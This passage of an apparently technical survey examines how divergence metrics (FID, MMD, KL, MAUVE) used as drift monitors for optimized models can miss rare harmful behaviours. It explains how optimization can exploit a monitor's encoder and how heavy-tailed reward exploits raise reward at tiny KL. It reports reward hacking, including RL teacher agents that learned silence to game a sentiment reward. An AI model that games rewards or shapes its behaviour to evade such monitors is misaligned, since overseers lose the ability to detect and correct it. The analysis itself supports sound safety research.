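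[2d + d(d + 1)/2] / N.

With 768 features, a common size for text encoders, and 10,000 outputs from each model, the bias is 29.7. Shifting the mean by one unit, a drift of 0.5 nats, adds only 1 to the reading. The analyst would need about 300,000 outputs from each model to reduce the bias to 1.

Subtracting the distance between two samples from the base model does not reliably remove the bias, because K depends on the model being evaluated. This is true even though the bias varies little between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in this example. Suppose the optimized model's outputs become 2 percent less spread out in every direction. Its expected reading is 29.4, lower than the 29.7 for an exact copy of the base model, because the narrower outputs reduce the bias by more than the drift raises the distance. A permutation test still detects this drift. After shuffling, both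 groups contain the same mixture of outputs, and the readings average 29.1, clearly below 29.4.

Chong and Forsyth found the same dependence in real generators. They trained two image models with identical architectures, and which one had the better FID depended on the sample size N. They correct for this by computing FID at several sample sizes, fitting a line to the values against 1/N, and extending it to 1/N = 0. This removes most of the bias but keeps the Gaussian assumption. In Jayasumana and colleagues' four-component example, the extrapolated value was also zero throughout.

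If there are no more samples than features, the covariance matrix is singular. With 512 images and 2,048 features, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 1,537 directions. These directions will generally differ between two samples from the same model, so the samples look very different. Software can still return a number, but it mostly reflects the sample size. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a stable FID. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), FID clearly separated synthetic from real ImageNet images only above 2,000 samples, although other distances did so with fewer. Reducing the number of features before computing the distance makes the covariance easier to estimate, but any drift in the discarded directions can no longer be detected.

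### Encoders and human judgement

Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include seat belts and bow ties but not human faces. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affect FID the most and found that they usually lay outside the face.

They then tested how far selection alone could lower FID. They generated 250,000 portraits with the image model StyleGAN2, gave each image a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimize FID from real portraits. Finally they drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. They measured the effect with Inception and three other encoders:

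| Encoder | Before selection | After selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV learned without category labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Visible flaws were about equally common in images with high and low weights. The distribution changed, as it does in best-of-n sampling, but FID fell by two-thirds without a clear improvement in the pictures. A drift monitor with the same encoder could therefore react strongly to a change that people barely notice.

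In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues compared encoders with human judgement on a larger scale. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, covering four datasets. More than 1,000 participants gave 207,000 judgements of whether an image was real or generated, and the share of wrong answers measured each model's realism. The researchers computed 17 metrics using nine encoders.

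With Inception features, no common metric correlated strongly with human judgement, except on the simplest dataset. Participants generally found images from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID often ranked those models below older generative adversarial networks (GANs). Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, brought the rankings much closer to human judgement. Switching between the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and a kernel distance hardly changed the ranking when the encoder stayed the same. For ordinary comparisons of image models, the encoder matters more than the distance. Chen's noise images are an exception because they were built to exploit the distance formula.

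Jayasumana and colleagues changed both the encoder and the distance. Their metric, CMMD, is the squared MMD between CLIP embeddings, computed with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth 10 and multiplied by 1,000. To test it, they compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version that stopped refining its images early. Three raters judged each pair of images for 1,633 prompts.

| | Full model | Early-stopped model |
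|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

KID is also an MMD, but it uses Inception features and gave the wrong order. Replacing the Fréchet distance with an MMD was therefore not enough to correct the order, which suggests that changing the encoder mattered most.

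In another test, the researchers encoded Muse's images as sequences of tokens, replaced each token at random with probability 0.2, and decoded the result. The images were visibly worse. CMMD rose from 0.721 to 1.190, while FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02.

Despite these results, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues regard FID as highly dependable for following the convergence of a single training run, and they consider a very large value a fairly reliable sign of failure. They are concerned about using FID to compare different architectures or training methods.

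### More recent image tests

No encoder suits every kind of image. *M3-Score* (2026) argues that CLIP lacks the specialist knowledge to assess medical scans because it was trained on natural images. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) points out that a single distance over whole images does not measure the number, size, or class of the objects in them. A generator could stop producing faraway pedestrians with little effect on such a distance.

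The reference set also affects the reading. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* reports experiments on six datasets. FID tended to improve with image quality on datasets whose embeddings lie close together, but on more dispersed datasets it could get worse even though the images got better. The same may hold for drift monitors, so a threshold chosen for a narrow set of prompts might not suit a broad one.

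Most distances also don't show the direction of a change. Swapping the two sets of outputs doesn't change FID or KID, so a high value can mean that a model has become erratic or repetitive. Chen's ZID test separates the two cases by comparing how similar the outputs are within each set. If a model has become repetitive, its outputs resemble one another more than the reference outputs do.

In high dimensions, MMD can almost entirely miss that one set is more repetitive than the other. Compared with randomly labeled sets, similarity is higher within the repetitive set and lower within the reference set. MMD adds these two deviations, so they largely cancel. ZID also uses their difference, which preserves the signal and shows which set is more repetitive. With 100 dimensions and 100 samples, KID's power was below 0.25 even when the outputs were 25 percent less spread out.

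Chen applied ZID to two diffusion models, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, while increasing guidance, a setting that makes images fit their category better but reduces their variety. ZID detected the departure from real images and correctly labelled the loss of variety at high guidance. It also gave Chen's noise images a score of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for real photographs. But ZID still relies on an encoder, so it cannot detect a change that leaves the embeddings the same.

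### MAUVE and text embeddings

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a widely used embedding metric for text. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, describe and test the procedure:

1. Collect texts from two sources, for example 5,000 by people and 5,000 by a model.
2. Pass each text through a language model such as GPT-2 and keep the vector at its last token.
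3. Reduce the number of dimensions, then sort all the vectors into clusters, for example 500.
4. Count how often each source's texts fall into each cluster.
5. Compare the two histograms using KL.

MAUVE computes the KL divergence of each histogram, p and q, from a mixture of the two, λp + (1 − λ)q. As λ varies from 0 to 1, the two KL values trace a curve, and the area under it gives a score between 0 and 1. Identical histograms score 1. Using mixtures keeps the KL finite when one source never produces texts in some cluster.

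The true KL between the histograms omits every difference between texts in the same cluster, so it can understate the drift. But an estimate from a finite sample is biased upward. With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts from each of two identical sources, the plain KL between the histograms averages about 0.1 nats instead of zero.

Pimentel and colleagues found that the histograms approximate the distributions over texts poorly. The frequency of a text's cluster correlated negatively with the probability that the language model gave the text. But across eight versions of GPT-2, divergences between clusters agreed better with human ratings than divergences between texts did, whichever formula the researchers used. They concluded that MAUVE's success comes from the clusters and not from its special divergence. A drift monitor that uses the same clusters will miss some differences between texts, even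 though ignoring those differences can improve a quality metric.

One experiment tested which changes the clusters capture by splitting 5,000 human-written web texts into two halves and altering one half. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. By this measure, the text without articles was closer to normal human writing than GPT-2's text. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect. Shuffling the words, or removing all common function words, made the two halves look completely different.

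The clusters also depend on the texts used to form them. Pimentel and colleagues tried to predict a text's sentiment, topic or author from its cluster. Clusters formed on general web text predicted sentiment, but they predicted topic and author poorly. Clusters predicted topic and author reasonably well only when they were formed on texts that differed in those respects. A developer can therefore change what the monitor detects without changing the encoder, by forming the clusters on different texts.

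He and colleagues tested MAUVE on Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. They replaced ten consecutive tokens in each paragraph with random ones and measured how much the score fell:

| Position of the random tokens | GPT-2 embeddings | RoBERTa embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.3% | −96.1% |
| Middle | −6.5% | −89.7% |
| End | −99.4% | −96.3% |

MAUVE uses the vector at the last token, and GPT-2's vectors mostly reflect the tokens just before them. RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing words, draws on the whole text. A monitor that uses GPT-2 embeddings might therefore miss a new opening line in every answer but raise an alarm over a new closing line.

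MAUVE also misses some errors with RoBERTa embeddings. When the researchers swapped sentences within a paragraph, its score did not reflect the growing disorder with either GPT-2 or RoBERTa. The score did reflect it with ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words, but removing articles such as "the" then lowered the score drastically. The same edit can thus have almost no effect on one monitor and a very large effect on another that follows the same procedure with a different encoder.

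These encoders are several years old, and newer ones may behave differently. The tests are easy to repeat because they need only ordinary text and a program that introduces the errors.

### Which representations detected simulated shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of reducing images to fewer numbers before testing for a change. They used small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and moving images, removing examples of one class, and making small changes designed to fool a classifier. Each shift affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the relevant images.

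The representations included the raw pixels, the class probabilities from a classifier trained on the original data, and 32 features from an autoencoder, a network built to compress images. One version of the autoencoder had no training at all. The researchers tested each representation with MMD or with a separate test on every feature, corrected for the number of tests. They also trained a "domain classifier" to tell old from new images and checked whether it did better than chance. The table gives the share of shifts detected at a 5 percent significance level:

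| Representation and test | 10 samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Class probabilities, separate tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

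Tests usually detected more shifts with a reduced representation than with raw pixels, but the best representation depended on the test. Class probabilities were the best representation for separate tests but among the weaker ones for MMD.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the shift. With class probabilities and separate tests, 100 samples were enough to detect 93 percent of the shifts that combined image changes with a missing class. For shifts that added only slight noise, the rate was just 10 percent even with 10,000 samples. When a shift affected 10 percent of the images, the detection rate was 25 percent with 100 samples and 66 percent with 10,000. When it affected all of them, the rates were 64 and 86 percent.

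Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any reduction to fewer features can hide a shift completely, because many images share the same reduced form. They expect this to be rare unless someone designs the shift to avoid detection. That expectation is less safe for training against a reward than for ordinary changes in data. If the developer includes the monitor's reading in the reward, the optimizer will favor changes that the monitor misses.

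### False alarms from length, format and topic

An encoder can also exaggerate a difference that has little to do with behavior. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiment, shorter texts changed the reading more than missing articles did. For images, compression and resizing alone can noticeably change FID. Rabanser and colleagues' method detected a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, a real difference that did not harm the classifier.

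The mix of topics can have a large effect on the reading. Suppose an encoder places answers about programming 10 units away from answers about cooking, and a harmful change in tone moves every answer by 1 unit. If the share of programming questions rises from 50 to 60 percent, the mean embedding also moves by 1 unit. The monitor would show about the same shift for a harmless change in the questions as for the harmful change in tone.

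Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of error. Developers can also group answers by length and format, compare the models within each group, and combine the results. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* does this for images, using groups that share properties such as object count, and adds a penalty if the group sizes differ. For drift monitoring, it is useful to report the within-group comparison and the penalty separately, because a change in answer length may itself be a harmful effect of training.

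Embeddings can also make a monitor less sensitive to changes in wording. In the AgentProv study, the test on text embeddings reacted to hidden system prompts much less often than the Hamming test did.

### When the reward uses the same encoder

If a reward model computes its score entirely from an embedding and the monitor uses the same embedding, then in the ideal case the embedding captures all of the drift. The ideal optimized model multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two outputs with the same embedding get the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. By the chain rule, the KL between the embedding distributions then equals the full KL between the output distributions. The same is true of best-of-n sampling with such a reward.

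The monitor still can't show whether the drift is harmful. If the encoder gives the 5 mg and 50 mg answers the same vector, the reward model scores them equally and the monitor treats them as the same answer. In real training, unlike the ideal case, an update that raises the reward can also change other behavior. If the shared encoder doesn't capture that change, the reward won't discourage it and the monitor won't report it.

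The risk is greater when training directly targets the features that the monitor uses. Chen's noise images are an extreme case. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a milder case in Projected FastGAN, an image generator trained with feedback from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They compared it with StyleGAN2 when both models had about the same FID. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its Fréchet distance on CLIP embeddings was much higher.

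*Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) compares ways of sampling from three image generators, one of which, SeFi-Image, works in a space built on DINOv2 features. The paper's own method had the lowest Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features in all nine comparisons. On CMMD, where lower is also better, it lost one comparison, scoring 0.602 against 0.559 for SeFi-Image's standard sampler. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator because CMMD uses CLIP features rather than DINOv2 features.

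He et al. observed a related bias in probability-based text metrics. They fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, then scored the generated texts with the original versions. The original small and medium models each gave the best score to texts from their own fine-tuned version. OPT-2.7b, a different and larger language model, ranked the texts in order of generator size.

A second encoder is a useful check only if its training differed enough from the first one's. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' portrait selection, ResNet-50 would have been a poor check on Inception because, despite its different architecture, it learned the same ImageNet categories. CLIP was a much better check because it learned a different task from different data.

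## How can rare or new outputs leave the reading near zero?

A divergence can be close to zero even when a model has started to do something new and harmful. This can happen even if the developer knows the true KL or MMD exactly. The reading stays low if the new outputs are a small share of the total or appear on only a few prompts. How low depends on the divergence used.

### What a small KL permits

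Take any event that an output either shows or does not show, such as a false medical claim. Let b be its probability under the base model and a its probability under the optimized model. By the data-processing inequality,

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

For a given b and a given KL, the largest a that satisfies this inequality is the highest rate that the reading permits:

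| Base probability | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |

At a divergence of 1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model can become 95,000 times as common. At 0.01 nats, it can still become about 1,600 times as common. Making the event rarer under the base model only modestly lowers the maximum rate it can reach, because its base probability enters the divergence only through a logarithm. Going from one in a million to one in a billion lowers that maximum by about half at most.

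A model can reach these rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the chain rule to separate the two-outcome term above from changes in the mix of outputs among failures and among acceptable answers. If training leaves both mixes unchanged, the whole KL comes from failures becoming more common.

A method may raise the probability of a rare event far less than its KL permits. Best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats by the usual formula, and a KL of 1.84 nats permits a one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of 16.5 percent. But best-of-16 multiplies the probability of any output by at most 16, so the event's probability cannot exceed 0.0016 percent.

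When drift moves a model towards one particular failure, KL can track the rate of that failure quite well. Reichherzer and colleagues studied models that had learned to avoid a failure, such as comparing two secret tokens in a way that leaks timing information. They reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the next-token probabilities and continued past the base model until failures became common. For six fine-tuned versions of one model, the failure rate was roughly the same function of KL over about four orders of magnitude. But a developer monitoring an ordinary training run does not know whether the drift is towards a particular failure.

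### A new habit within a fixed KL budget

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how a model can change its behavior while the total KL stays modest. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's part and served as the teacher's base model. The agent's architecture kept the total KL over a 256-token episode within 10 nats in some runs and 20 nats in others.

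The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1, and empty turns left room for more turns. Most of the KL came from the first few replies. After several empty turns, silence was the obvious continuation even for the base model, so staying silent added little more KL. The 20-nat agents could keep up the pattern, while the 10-nat agents did so only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agents in 85 percent of cases and to the 20-nat agents in 89 percent.

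A total of 10 nats over the episode is only 0.04 nats per token. Longer episodes lowered the per-token figure further, but empty replies stayed about as frequent at a total of 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

They also question whether the base model is the right reference. A divergence limit of 10 nats lets a behavior with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 become certain. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. A model trained to predict people must give some probability to things people never do, because its data cannot rule them out, and reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

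A small KL of the optimized model from the base model therefore does not imply a small KL from the people the base model imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base and optimized models both take it 1 percent of the time. The KL between the two models is zero and the KL of the people from the base model is 0.01 nats, but the KL of the optimized model from the people is infinite.

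### A rare new behavior

The simplest model of a rare new behavior is a mixture:

π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε π_H.

The optimized model draws most of its outputs from the base model's distribution and the remaining share ε from a new distribution π_H. Let A be the set of outputs that π_H can produce, and let q be the probability that the base model produces an output in A. The three divergences respond very differently to this change.

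For forward KL, π(y) is at least (1 − ε)π₀(y) for every output y. The log-ratio log(π₀/π) therefore never exceeds −log(1 − ε), and neither does its average:

forward KL ≤ −log(1 − ε) ≈ ε.

This limit applies to any new output. Forward KL averages over texts from the base model, which almost never include the new behavior, so it reflects only a slight drop in the probability of the old outputs.

For reverse KL, the two-outcome inequality applies to the set A. Its probability rises from q to about ε, if q is much smaller than ε, so

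reverse KL ≥ about ε log(ε/q) − ε.

The leading term, ε log(ε/q), grows as the new behavior becomes less likely under the base model, because reverse KL averages over the optimized model's texts, which include this behavior. The bound is exact when the optimized model produces the outputs in A in the same relative proportions as the base model. If it instead repeats one fixed template, reverse KL is higher.

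For MMD, the average feature vector of the mixture lies a fraction ε of the way from the base model's average to that of π_H. Hence

MMD²(π, π₀) = ε² MMD²(π_H, π₀).

If the kernel gives scores between 0 and 1, the last factor is at most 2, so MMD² is at most 2ε². The squared distance between mean embeddings is also multiplied by ε².

With q at one in a million, and new outputs in the base model's own proportions, the readings are:

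| Share of new outputs (ε) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Largest possible MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 0.000002 |

For a service that gives a million answers a day, the middle row means that harmful answers rise from about one a day to 10,000, but reverse KL is only 0.082 nats. In Amini and colleagues' work, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews had a KL more than 80 times as high. If the base probability were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, reverse KL would rise to 0.22 nats, while forward KL and the limit on MMD² would barely change.

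The change is even harder to detect with MMD². In the earlier 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, the null distribution had a standard deviation of 0.00033 with 100 outputs from each model. That is larger than the highest MMD² that any kernel with scores from 0 to 1 could give for a 1 percent share. An auditor can reduce this noise by collecting more outputs, but a tenfold fall in ε reduces MMD² a hundredfold.

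### Forward and reverse KL as monitors

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study the same mixture in an appendix to *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They prove the two KL bounds and illustrate them with an example whose outputs are numbers instead of texts. The base model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimized model draws 95 percent of its outputs from that distribution and 5 percent from a second one, centred 6 standard deviations away.

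Forward KL is 0.05 nats and reverse KL is 0.70, about 14 times as much. When the new cluster is Δ standard deviations away, reverse KL is approximately ε(log ε + Δ²/2 − 1). Moving the cluster from 6 to 8 standard deviations away would therefore double reverse KL to 1.40 nats and leave forward KL at 0.05.

The order reverses when a model loses a behavior. Li, Woo and colleagues also compare a base model that has two separate clusters of outputs with an optimized model that keeps only one. Forward KL is then 8.31 nats and reverse KL is 0.69. Reverse KL is close to log 2 because every output in the remaining cluster has become about twice as likely. When the lost behavior is rarer, reverse KL is near zero. If a safety warning disappears from 1 percent of answers, reverse KL is 0.01 nats, the same as for the lost flattering answer in the two-answer example.

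The paper therefore treats reverse KL as a way to detect new behaviors and forward KL as a way to detect lost ones. Training dashboards usually show only reverse KL, so they are more likely to reveal a new shortcut than a lost safeguard. In the paper's training runs, reverse KL was also the better indicator of newly learned shortcuts.

Harmless drift makes the new cluster harder to see. If the main cluster shifts by δ standard deviations, both KLs rise by about δ²/2. With 5 percent of outputs in the new cluster, the readings are:

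| Shift of the main cluster (δ) | Forward KL without → with new cluster | Reverse KL without → with new cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.043 → 0.094 | 0.043 → 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 → 0.171 | 0.120 → 0.819 |
| 1.0 | 0.477 → 0.528 | 0.477 → 1.161 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 → 2.051 | 2.000 → 2.624 |

Li, Woo and colleagues repeated the comparison over a grid of shifts and cluster sizes, with 2,048 samples for each reading. They counted an alarm when the new cluster raised the reading by at least five standard errors. Forward KL gave an alarm in 22 percent of the grid and reverse KL in 63 percent. These percentages depend on the range of values in the grid. The calculation assumes that the developer knows what the reading would have been without the new cluster, but in a real run, a reverse KL of 2.6 nats could equally come from a slightly larger harmless shift.

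One remedy is to subtract forward from reverse KL. A shift of the main cluster adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out. In the table, the difference stays between 0.57 and 0.65 nats. But changes in spread do not cancel out, as noted in the paper. If the main cluster becomes half as wide, forward KL exceeds reverse KL by 0.49 nats, which would offset most of the signal. This could realistically happen, because training for a reward often makes outputs less varied.

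A successful alarm also does not show that the new cluster is harmful. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one. It proves that no monitor can detect such errors from the training record alone, even if the record includes every output, probability and gradient. With the same checker, training proceeds identically whether all accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so every divergence has the same value in both cases. Only outside information about correctness, such as a human audit of some answers, can distinguish the two cases.

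### When rare outputs earn enormous rewards

The mixture shows that a rare behavior can add little to KL. Whether optimization favors that behavior depends on the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some rewards the expected proxy reward can grow without limit while reverse KL tends to zero.

Their condition is that the reward has a heavy tail under the base model. This means that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−sx) with s > 0. Extreme rewards are then rare, but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. It does this by multiplying the probability of all outputs above t by one factor and of all outputs below t by another. The outputs above the threshold each earn more than t, so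 together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P₀),

where P₀ is the base probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P₀) grows more slowly than t, so this expression tends to zero as the threshold rises. Since c can be as large as one likes, so can the gain in reward.

A Pareto distribution gives concrete numbers. Suppose that, under the base model, the probability of a reward above x is 1/x² for every x of at least 1. The average reward is 2, and the average among outputs above t is 2t. Now raise the probability of exceeding t from 1/t² to 1/√t. The new average reward is 2√t plus a remainder of about 2, and the KL follows from the two-outcome formula:

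| Threshold t | Base probability | New probability | Average reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 22 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 202 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 2,002 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.01% | 20,002 | 0.0027 |

In the last row, the average reward is 10,000 times its original value, although 99.99 percent of the outputs still come from below the threshold, in almost the same proportions as before. If the extreme rewards are errors of the reward model, the outputs that receive them bring no real benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

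The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including damage. If the rewards column listed the financial loss from each output, the expected loss would rise 10,000-fold at a KL of 0.0027 nats. A small KL therefore does not limit expected harm when the worst outputs are bad enough.

The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to drive both reward and KL to high values. They worry more about a cap or target on KL. Once KL reaches the cap, an optimizer can still raise the reward by making rare exploits more extreme, possibly reducing ordinary quality.

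A bounded reward rules out the unlimited growth. A model with a finite context length can produce only finitely many outputs, so its rewards always have a maximum, but the theorem still matters in practice if that maximum is very high and the tail looks heavy up to it. Developers can clip the reward, but this discards information when large values are real. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward treated all large losses alike.

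### Light tails and independent errors

When the reward has light tails, a small KL limits the change in average reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain tends to zero as KL does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) relates the gain to the square root of KL when the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution.

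The limit follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let f be λ times the reward minus its base average. For a sub-Gaussian reward, log E exp(f) under the base model is at most λ²σ²/2, so

KL ≥ λ · gain − λ²σ²/2.

Choosing λ = gain/σ² gives gain ≤ σ√(2·KL). At a KL of 0.02 nats, the average reward can rise by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. For the Pareto reward, E exp(f) is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality sets no limit on the gain.

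A limit on proxy reward does not guarantee quality. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true quality V plus an error X. They show that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weight β approaches zero. The ideal optimized model multiplies base probabilities by exp((X + V)/β), which is exp(X/β) times exp(V/β). Because X and V are independent, the factor exp(X/β) does not change the distribution of V, so training improves quality as if the reward contained no error.

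Independence is a strong assumption, and real reward errors seem to violate it. In one counterexample from the paper, V has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Outputs with very high proxy reward then come almost entirely from the range where errors occur, so their average quality never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a higher V within that range also makes a high total more likely, which moves the limit to 1.)

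El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) adds that when the error depends on the goal, a lighter tail is not always safer. In its example with a heavy-tailed error of this kind, the goal falls to zero faster when the error's tail is lighter.

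### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, partly because of one outlier. Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof.

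Random sampling says little about outputs with a probability of one in a trillion, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Suppose a model produced this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise wrote like Llama. Its reverse KL would be about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) = 13.35 nats.

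The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.0257, but its formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. The 0.0257 would be right if the base model's average reward were −0.3329 instead of 0.3329. Either way, the gain is tiny. For the same KL, a developer could keep only the best 1 in 600,000 of Llama's outputs. If rewards are normally distributed, all of these would score more than 4.6 standard deviations above average.

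This example also shows where reverse KL works well. A gibberish string that the base model would practically never write raises reverse KL sharply, even if it makes up only 1 percent of outputs. To stay below 0.1 nats, the model could use the string only about once in 13,000 outputs. Fluent text with a harmful meaning raises it much less, because the base model can express that meaning in many ways, whose probabilities add up.

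In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scores highly, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Rewards that look light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore still become heavy-tailed under strong optimization.

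They propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The version of order 2 is

D₂ = log E[π(y)/π₀(y)],

with the average taken over outputs of the optimized model. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas D₂ averages the ratio itself and takes the logarithm afterwards. In the Pareto example, D₂ is approximately log t. It rises from 4.6 to 18.4 over the four rows of the table, while KL falls from 0.60 to 0.0027. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy tails, those that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ.

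In the third row of the table, 1 output in 1,000 accounts for nearly all of the average, so a batch without such an output gives a D₂ of almost exactly zero. D₂ has an advantage over KL when both are computed exactly, but much of that advantage disappears if the sample is too small to contain the rare outputs.

### Averages over prompts

A change can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 asks about drug doses during pregnancy, and on these prompts the optimized model always gives a harmful answer that the base model gives once in 22,000 attempts. If the model is unchanged on all other prompts, the KL is 10 nats on the dosage prompts and zero elsewhere, so the mean is 0.01 nats. The mean would be the same if every prompt had a KL of 0.01 nats, a change that few users would notice.

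Reichherzer and colleagues point out that the mean over prompts is itself a KL, between two distributions of prompt–response pairs. The limits on event probabilities therefore still hold for the service's traffic as a whole, but they need not hold for people who send a particular kind of prompt. If the mean is 0.1 nats, a group that sends 1 percent of the prompts can have a KL of up to 10 nats.

A limit on the KL of each prompt would be much stricter. Zhang and colleagues state the standard training problem with such a limit, but their experiments, like most training software, use a penalty averaged over prompts. With that penalty, the ideal model trades reward against KL separately on each prompt, and can move very far where the reward for doing so is large enough. Cohen and colleagues define KL in their theory as the maximum over everything the agent might observe. A developer cannot compute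 this maximum over all possible prompts, but can check the highest values in a test set as well as the mean.

Even the highest values cover only the prompts in the test set. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a study that compared models' answers instead of computing KL. The study compared a model that had learned to assume its user was female with the original model, using a general collection of user prompts. Neither of its two methods found the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to express it, and even then it rarely did. Both methods instead reported that the fine-tuning had made answers shorter and less detailed, which was a side effect.

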